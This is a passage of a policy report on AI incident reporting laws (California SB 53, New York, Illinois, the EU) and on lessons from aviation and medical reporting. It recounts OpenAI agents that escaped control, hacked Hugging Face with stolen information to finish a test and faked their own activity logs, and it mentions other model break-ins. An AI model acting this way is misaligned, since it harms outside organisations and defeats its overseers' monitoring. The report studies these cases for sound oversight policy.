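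Detection had clearly improved since July, when OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. In August it had made monitoring of models' reasoning compulsory for this kind of training, so it had changed its practices as well as publishing the lessons of a failure. Stopping a run was still a problem. OpenAI had also announced in August that, after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether the September alert fell into that category. OpenAI alone decides which alerts do, and when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

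### Investigators by invitation

No outside body had the authority to investigate these incidents for the public and publish what it found. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its technical findings. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and the three published their own report on the models' behavior.

Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms of this review. It covered roughly the week of the Hugging Face breach and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the researchers had only a few days on site. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that such groups depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement even if the three researchers were candid. They could not follow the evidence into the months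 before July, when, according to OpenAI's own report, the warnings were missed, or discover the German wiki unless it fell within their brief.

Anthropic and the UK institute also turned to METR for outside reviews. A single nonprofit was therefore expected to examine incidents at two competing companies and a government body, and to negotiate the scope of each review with the organization involved. The institute had its own failures to explain, so it was a less natural choice to investigate the companies than it might have seemed.

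Police involvement was just as haphazard. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

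## Incident reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

A California law on reporting serious AI incidents had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials did not think the law covered the attack, so OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary. New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition of a reportable incident in laws that take effect in January 2027. The European Union uses a different definition.

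### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had passed that threshold, and it expected other major laboratories to pass it soon. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties.

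Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law does not prescribe what these practices should be. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

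The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, large or small. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
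4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model evading the control of its developer or user, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

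The child's overdose in the health chatbot example would not qualify. The chatbot company did not train the model, so it is not a frontier developer. The firm that trained the model may be one, but bad advice to a parent is unlikely to count as a loss of control.

In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

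California's public records law does not apply to these reports. The office can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, and from 2027 it must produce an anonymized summary every year. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary of one or two incidents could easily reveal who was involved, and the office may have to leave out the most useful details.

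SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not list journalists as recipients, so this protection would not cover people like the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki.

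Only the attorney general can sue a large developer, for up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under it.

### The Hugging Face breach and the threshold

On August 10 a committee of the California legislature held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

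The first kind of incident, involving model weights, requires a death or injury, and the attack caused neither. The attack comes closer to the second kind, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight after evading their developer's control, which matches two of the three scenarios in the definition of catastrophic risk. But they did not hurt anyone, and nobody has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion. The third kind, loss of control, also requires a death or injury, so the attack does not qualify even though OpenAI arguably lost control of its models.

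That leaves deception, the only kind that requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined it for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organization. They found each part of the definition open to dispute:

- **Deception.** The agents bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to complete a test. They may have been deceiving OpenAI, or they may simply have tried every available way of solving the task.
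- **The exception for evaluations.** This probably does not apply, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- **Higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills do raise the risk, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach with no injuries and limited financial damage is a long way from a catastrophe.

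They conclude that it is unclear whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover the attack. The question was hypothetical for New York and Illinois, because neither state's law was in force.

The case for reporting has since become stronger. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the outside researchers OpenAI had invited reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This is good evidence of deception, and it appeared after Snow had testified. Whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met is still debatable, but Snow's answer now seems more definite than the law's wording justifies.

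Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the definition is circular. The state wants reports so that it can learn whether a model was being deceptive or how much the risk has increased, but a company may need a long investigation to establish these things, and until then it can argue that it has nothing to report.

Even a compulsory report might have added little in this case. If the 15 days began when OpenAI compared findings with Hugging Face on July 20, a report would have been due on August 4. By then, both companies had published more than the state's form covers. The law would be more useful against a company that stayed silent. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure exposes the most forthcoming companies to the most scrutiny.

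California's Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow reporting duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible for ordinary break-ins. But an attack by a company's own escaped models is the kind of event lawmakers had in mind when they wrote about loss of control, and the law requires a report only if someone is hurt.

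Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies have had no reportable incidents or have had some and failed to report them. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

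New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 the reporting duty applies in only one of the three states, California. Large developers in Illinois will have another year before they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor.

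The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, education or law enforcement. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A 2025 code of practice explains how these developers can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55.

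*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) explains that Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but that the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The postponed requirements include keeping activity logs for at least six months, so a provider may have to report an incident before the Act requires it to keep the records that would explain what happened. The table lists the EU deadlines and fines from the Act as adopted in 2024 and from the 2025 code.

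| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2026, with related requirements postponed | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
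| Trigger | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
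| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | No | No separate duty |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | National authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Set by member states | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

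All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and all three reserve their penalties for failing to report for large developers.

The reporting period starts earlier in New York and Illinois than in California. Developers have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they cannot wait until they finish investigating. OpenAI said it was late to report the Medicare breach because it was checking the facts. A rule like New York's would not allow that excuse for a critical safety incident. But nobody was physically hurt in the breach, so there would be the same dispute over whether it met the definition of a critical safety incident, and the deadline would apply only if it did.

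New York has more power to fix this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could ask for logs or a full account of the cause without a new law, though it is less clear whether it could also require reports of lesser incidents. SB 53 gives California's office no comparable power. New York also charges large developers for the cost of running the program, as does Illinois under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This gives the regulators funding that grows with their workload, much as INPO's fees did.

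The EU's reporting triggers are broader. Under Article 73, one person's death or serious injury can trigger a report, even if nobody lost control of the AI. This comes closer to covering the health chatbot case, although a chatbot the EU treats as a medical device would mostly fall under the separate reporting rules for devices. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack much better than any of California's four kinds of incident. OpenAI has already used the EU's system to report the German wiki incident.

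The possible fines also differ. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's fine of up to 3% could reach $300 million, 100 times the most that New York or Illinois could impose for a repeat violation.

### When a company breaks its own framework

SB 53 also changes the legal status of companies' promises. The White House commitments carried no penalties, but California can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The company still decides what to promise, but it must follow its published framework until it changes it.

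The Midas Project, a watchdog group, invoked this rule in February 2026 when it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. But the company read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and it did not believe this one could.

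OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In his view, OpenAI was blaming unclear wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

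The weakness in OpenAI's position is that it made a safeguard depend on a condition it could not measure, then decided for itself that the condition was not met. But a court would have to start from the framework's wording, which OpenAI wrote. Relying on the wording gives companies an unfortunate incentive to keep their promises vague.

SB 53 also lets companies change their frameworks, provided they publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. The new version does not have to be as strict as the old one, so the law would not have stopped four leading companies from weakening their promises to pause development. It would have made them explain the change if those promises were part of their frameworks.

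Still, the complaint shows that publication helps. In September 2025, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that legislators had removed independent audits from the bill, and predicted that catching a company would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. The Midas Project, though an outside group, could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it said about its model, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish both. But outsiders can only find violations that are visible in public documents. If a company claims to have a safeguard that doesn't work, exposing it will probably still take a whistleblower or an auditor.

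### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, 2026, a month after admitting responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this "a surprising 180". OpenAI (2025) had asked the state a year earlier, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

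Compulsory monitoring would address a gap in incident reporting. A reporting deadline, even one of 72 hours, starts only once a company notices an incident, so it has no effect if nobody checks the records. Anthropic, for example, did not discover its models' earliest break-in for months.

OpenAI's definition is still fairly narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach, but it might not cover the German wiki incident, where agents were mainly posting messages. It also seems to exclude the training run that OpenAI lost control of in September, unless the model threatened someone else's data. Such escapes are useful near misses that a regulator would want to know about before a more damaging one occurs.

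Some observers questioned OpenAI's motives. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays one journalist's view that the company gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Calvin found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now described itself as a supporter of SB 53, but he welcomed the request. He said many policymakers are still surprised to learn that a model can be dangerous before its release.

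Another objection is that stricter rules would protect OpenAI from competition. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, argued that small developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff, technology and review committees. OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 about the burden on early-stage companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays" to its own research. Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be necessary.

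California's current law limits this problem because a company has no duties unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that can afford that much computing power can probably afford to monitor what the model does. The problem would grow if California lowered the threshold, or if training became cheap enough for small companies to cross it routinely.

Too many reports could also overwhelm the regulator, because SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report from a developer. If the law had covered all the tens of thousands of incidents that Axios reported in September, the office could have missed the few serious cases among the trivial ones. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope in its title. Narrow rules do save everyone work if companies can easily tell which events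 they cover, but the dispute over deception shows that SB 53 is unclear about this.

Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to collect more information without creating so much work. Only the most severe incidents would need an immediate report. For others, a company could send a brief notice first and a full account after fixing the problem, or combine many minor events into a periodic summary. Companies would have to report events from which the government could learn something new about AI risk, including surprising behavior, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failed safeguards, even if nobody got hurt. These criteria also need interpretation, so Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to refine them through rules and drop types of incident that are no longer informative.

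California already requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could also list lesser incidents. However, SB 53 does not include the summaries among the reports the office may share with other parts of government. Arnold and Llerena criticize such limits because the federal government is better equipped to deal with national security threats. New York's law explicitly allows its office to share the summaries.

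On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting proposals, published on November 18, include broader incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The legislature would still have to enact them.

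### Putting the law into practice

A week before those proposals appeared, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53. It presents the law as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers who act before they understand the risks may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, while the government checks their claims.

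Singer and colleagues identify several choices California has to make early, including which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Their report may have some influence, since one of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another writer has joined Anthropic and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing for experts with the companies it oversees.

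SB 53's provisions for checking companies' claims are weak. The law does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand logs, interview engineers or inspect a company's systems. The office can read what a developer sends and pass some of it on. The attorney general can sue, but first needs a reason to suspect a violation. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers because authorities often won't know which details they need until after a serious incident. In July those details included how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had received, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behavior before. OpenAI answered some of these questions in August, but SB 53 would not have required it to answer any of them in an incident report.

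## Aviation's model: confidential reports and independent investigation

After a plane crash, American investigators routinely collect the kind of evidence that California's emergency office cannot demand from AI developers, such as logs. Wei and Heim observe that advocates of voluntary AI reporting most often propose copying aviation. Three federal agencies share responsibility for aviation safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot punish anyone who ignores them. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

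### Why three bodies share the work

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem with Mythos 5 in July 2026.

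The FAA started a reporting program the following spring but soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because pilots were unlikely to admit their mistakes to the agency that could ground them. NASA has no power over pilots or airlines, and it does not let the system's analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

Congress also separated investigation from regulation because an accident may expose failings in the government's own oversight. It created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes a case where this mattered. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The NTSB found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane. It blamed Boeing's training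 and supervision, but also named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause, a finding that would have been harder to publish for investigators who answered to the FAA.

The NTSB has to rely on persuasion, and it usually succeeds. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board has closed. This figure excludes open recommendations, and some of the success depends on the FAA, which can turn a recommendation into a binding rule.

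### One pilot's report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, recalls in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that he once flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to remain clear, and he thought the controller had cleared him to enter. The mistake had no consequences, but he had broken a rule, and he reported himself to NASA.

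The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what a pilot gains by reporting a violation. He has ten days to file, counting from the violation or from when he should have noticed it. The FAA will not use his report against him. If it learns of the violation another way, for example from a controller, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine him or suspend his license. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found him in violation during the previous five years, and he must prove that he filed on time.

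The pilot's proof that he filed a report is a strip at the top of the form with his name and contact details. NASA stamps it with the time, sends it back to him and keeps no copy. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the other steps. Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. One of them may phone the pilot to ask for details, such as which words he heard. They combine reports of the same event, remove anything that could identify the people involved, and add the most useful reports to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

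NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Otherwise, according to the FAA, the system has never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

When a report reveals a hazard, the analysts send an alert to whoever can fix it, though NASA cannot order changes. One alert in 2023 concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standard, but that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. Another alert pointed out that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and the FAA promised to correct this within the year.

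AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that the system received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025. Since 1976, NASA has collected more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, estimates about 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines forward 85% of these from their own reporting programs, so the system depends heavily on those programs.

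The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or $24 per report. That is cheap, but the small budget limits how much analysts can do. Some years ago the system's director, Linda Connell, told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997 and that her staff could fully process only 20% of reports.

The reports cannot show how often something goes wrong, since filing is voluntary and, as NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains, NASA does not verify them. NASA credits the system with considerable input into a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions, but admits that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

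### Seven design choices

Aviation's system is one of many possible designs. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They identified seven dimensions on which the systems differ.

In the health chatbot example, the chatbot told a mother the wrong dose, but she checked the label. Suppose she replies that the label gives a different dose, and an engineer at the company comes across her message. The table compares NASA's choices with those that would suit a report from the engineer.

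| Dimension | Options | NASA's system | The chatbot near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders or governments | Mostly aviation workers, to an agency that does not regulate them | The engineer or the mother, to a body that does not regulate AI companies |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety, since nobody attacked the chatbot |
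| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents | Near miss |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database without names | An alert to other companies using the same model, and a public lesson without names |

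The four levels of risk are stages of the same event. The flawed chatbot is the hazard, and a dangerous situation arises when a parent who has the stronger medicine asks it for a dose. A near miss or a harm event can follow only after that. A system that accepts reports only of harm events would miss three chances to fix the flaw.

Confidentiality works better here than full anonymity because an analyst will probably need to call the engineer back. The engineer may know which version of the model gave the answer and what instructions the company had given it, but not think to include them in the report.

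Several of these choices would be different for the case of the father whose child went to hospital. The company would have to report the overdose to a regulator, and an audit or a penalty might follow. Since learning and accountability require different designs, AI probably needs at least two reporting channels. Too many channels also cause problems. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

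The framework helps designers notice what they have to decide, but they cannot use it to determine whether the result will work. Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

### Protecting the person who reports

Aviation's bargain does not carry over easily to AI, because an AI engineer has no license that the government could suspend. She is more likely to worry that her employer will fire her or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator's promise not to penalize her would not prevent either.

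NASA's confidential reporting system for railroads comes closer to what she needs. Agreements between the government and participating railroads protect reporters from discipline by their employers as well as from government penalties. In AI, a statute would have to provide the same protection at companies that refused to sign such agreements. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but a wrong dose of painkiller is far less serious than the risks it covers.

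The company also fears lawsuits. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but the figure suggests that many incidents go unreported for this reason. Such protection may deprive victims of evidence. Lawmakers could limit the loss by protecting only the report itself, so that the child's parents could still obtain the conversation, the model's instructions and other records that exist whether or not a report is filed.

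A reader of Accascina's article argued that immunity may attract few reports from AI companies. Pilots report partly because they want immunity, which is valuable to them because controllers may already have seen the violation. Nobody outside an AI company is watching in the same way, and a company that expects its failure to stay secret gains little from immunity unless someone else can discover the failure. The same reader doubted that voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the breaches of 2026. Protecting individual employees would be easier to defend, and NASA's system also takes its reports from individuals.

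### The medical model and its missing reports

Medicine offers another model. A drug's rare side effects often appear only after doctors have prescribed it to many people, so governments collect reports of adverse events from manufacturers, doctors and patients. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that AI needs the same kind of reporting. Developers cannot test every use of a general-purpose model before release, and they know much more about its failures than regulators do. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration already have powers to act against unsafe products, including some that use AI, but they often lack the information to use those powers.

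This approach suits the dosing error better than aviation's does. A doctor who sees one overdose may blame the parent, but a central office that receives five similar reports from different hospitals can notice that all five families used chatbots built on the same model.

The office would need those five reports, but medicine is notorious for underreporting. Dixon and Frase compare two systems that covered hospitals in New York State. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from New York hospitals. The ratio of 63 to 1 may exaggerate the effect of mandatory reporting, because the Joint Commission collected only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. But this narrower definition seems unlikely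 to explain the whole gap.

Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with helping to reduce operations on the wrong patient or body part. The state recorded 25 such events in 2002 and 17 in 2003, after it had introduced new procedures. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be due to chance.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend a legal duty to report a narrow set of severe events, with voluntary reporting for the rest. They warn that broad or vague duties can discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the receiving office with poor reports. But a narrow duty risks missing events that should be reported. In California, officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. Lawmakers could start with a narrow list and let the regulator add to it.

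### Two proposals for the United States

Dixon and Frase's proposal, published by Georgetown University's CSET, combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting in one federal framework. A central authority would set minimum requirements, including a common way of classifying incidents, and agencies could adapt them to their own fields. The reason for common requirements again comes from health care, where more than half the states based their reporting rules on the same list of serious events, but many changed the list or its definitions, so nobody can simply add up the results. An independent agency would investigate significant AI incidents, and automatic recording would supply technical evidence, as an aircraft's flight recorders do.

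This is the more complete of the two plans because it covers both collecting reports and investigating causes. It is also much harder to pass, since it requires new legal duties, a new agency and agreement on definitions that experts still dispute.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, offers a more modest plan for a voluntary federal hub, probably at NIST. The hub would accept reports of both harmful incidents and hazards, require as few details as possible, and let contributors reveal their identity only to its staff. Employees who reported credible threats would get legal protection from retaliation. Contributors who let the hub share an anonymous version of their report could see more of the hub's data, or see it sooner.

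Croxton and colleagues estimate that the system would cost $10–25 million a year. Even the lower figure is more than three times what NASA pays to process its aviation reports. That seems reasonable for a system that has to cover problems ranging from biased hiring tools to assistance with biological weapons. But the range is a rough guide, because they derived it from the budgets of other government programs.

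The hub's staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court, and this could undermine the hub. Croxton and colleagues want to minimize retribution against companies that report voluntarily, but a careful company lawyer would notice that this is much weaker than the FAA's promise not to use a pilot's report against him. The hub would do better to remove identities before sharing anything with an enforcement agency, with narrow exceptions such as crimes.

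*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger incentive to contribute. Developers would report incidents and near misses to governments, independent experts and one another, but only those that contributed would receive their rivals' reports. Commercially sensitive details about how they build their models would go to governments alone. But small companies and open-source developers may have little to contribute, so they could miss lessons they need.

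Accascina makes a similar criticism of SAFE, the industry exchange that the Linux Foundation proposed in August 2026. Participating organizations would run it, with governments only as observers, so it has no counterpart to NASA. He would keep the reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, as NASA does.

Kolt and colleagues also list what a government body needs before it can receive such reports: secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the legal authority to respond. NASA's system has the first three but lacks the fourth, which is partly why people trust it. That is a good reason to copy aviation's division of labor as well as its reporting form.

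### How far the comparison holds

A plane crash is usually impossible to hide. When a panel blew out of an airliner, all 177 people on board knew, and the NTSB could start work within hours. AI can also fail visibly, as when a robotaxi hits someone. But an AI system could privately give a thousand parents the wrong dose for a child's medicine, and each family whose child fell ill might think it was the only one. An AI investigation board would therefore depend on other people's reports much more than the NTSB does.

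Aircraft also change slowly. The NTSB took more than 17 months to finish its report on the Alaska Airlines accident, and the lessons were still useful because airlines fly the same planes for decades. An AI company might replace its model several times in 17 months. However, the NTSB does not always wait for its final report to make recommendations. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the NTSB issued urgent recommendations on separating helicopters from airliners there, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. An AI board could also issue urgent recommendations while the faulty model was still in use.

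Another difference is that airlines share airports, controllers, charts and types of aircraft, so correcting one chart helps every pilot who uses it. AI systems are used in many industries, and Wei and Heim point out that their harms will involve far more kinds of people and organizations than aviation's do. The difference is smaller when many products use the same underlying model. A dozen health chatbots with the same flaw are rather like a dozen airlines flying the same defective plane, though there may be no list of the affected chatbots.

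Aviation's model also depends partly on its culture. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but AI companies have almost no unions. The FAA also works closely with the aviation industry through these programs, and a similar relationship in AI could lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee.

Copying the form of aviation's reporting system is not enough, as the railroads' experience shows. The Federal Railroad Administration modeled its confidential system on aviation's and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. NASA expected about 4,000 railroad reports a year in 2025, at roughly the same total cost as its 126,000 aviation reports. A neutral host helps, but the FAA also involved the aviation industry early in the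 design and gave individual pilots a direct reason to file.

### What an AI investigation board would need

An investigator tries to find out why something happened. In the dosing case, the possible causes include a recent update and the chatbot company's instruction to keep answers short. The investigator could put the father's question 200 times to the chatbot as it was that day, then repeat the test twice, once with the earlier version of the model and once with only the instruction removed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot fails to ask about the medicine's strength 180 times in the first test, 175 times with the earlier version and 10 times without the instruction. In that case, the update had little effect and the instruction was the main cause.

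To run this test, the investigator needs the old versions of the model, of the instructions and settings that the chatbot company added, and of any outside documents the chatbot could consult. Two companies hold these materials, and either might overwrite them during a routine update. The duty to preserve them should therefore begin as soon as a company learns of a serious incident, before the board asks.

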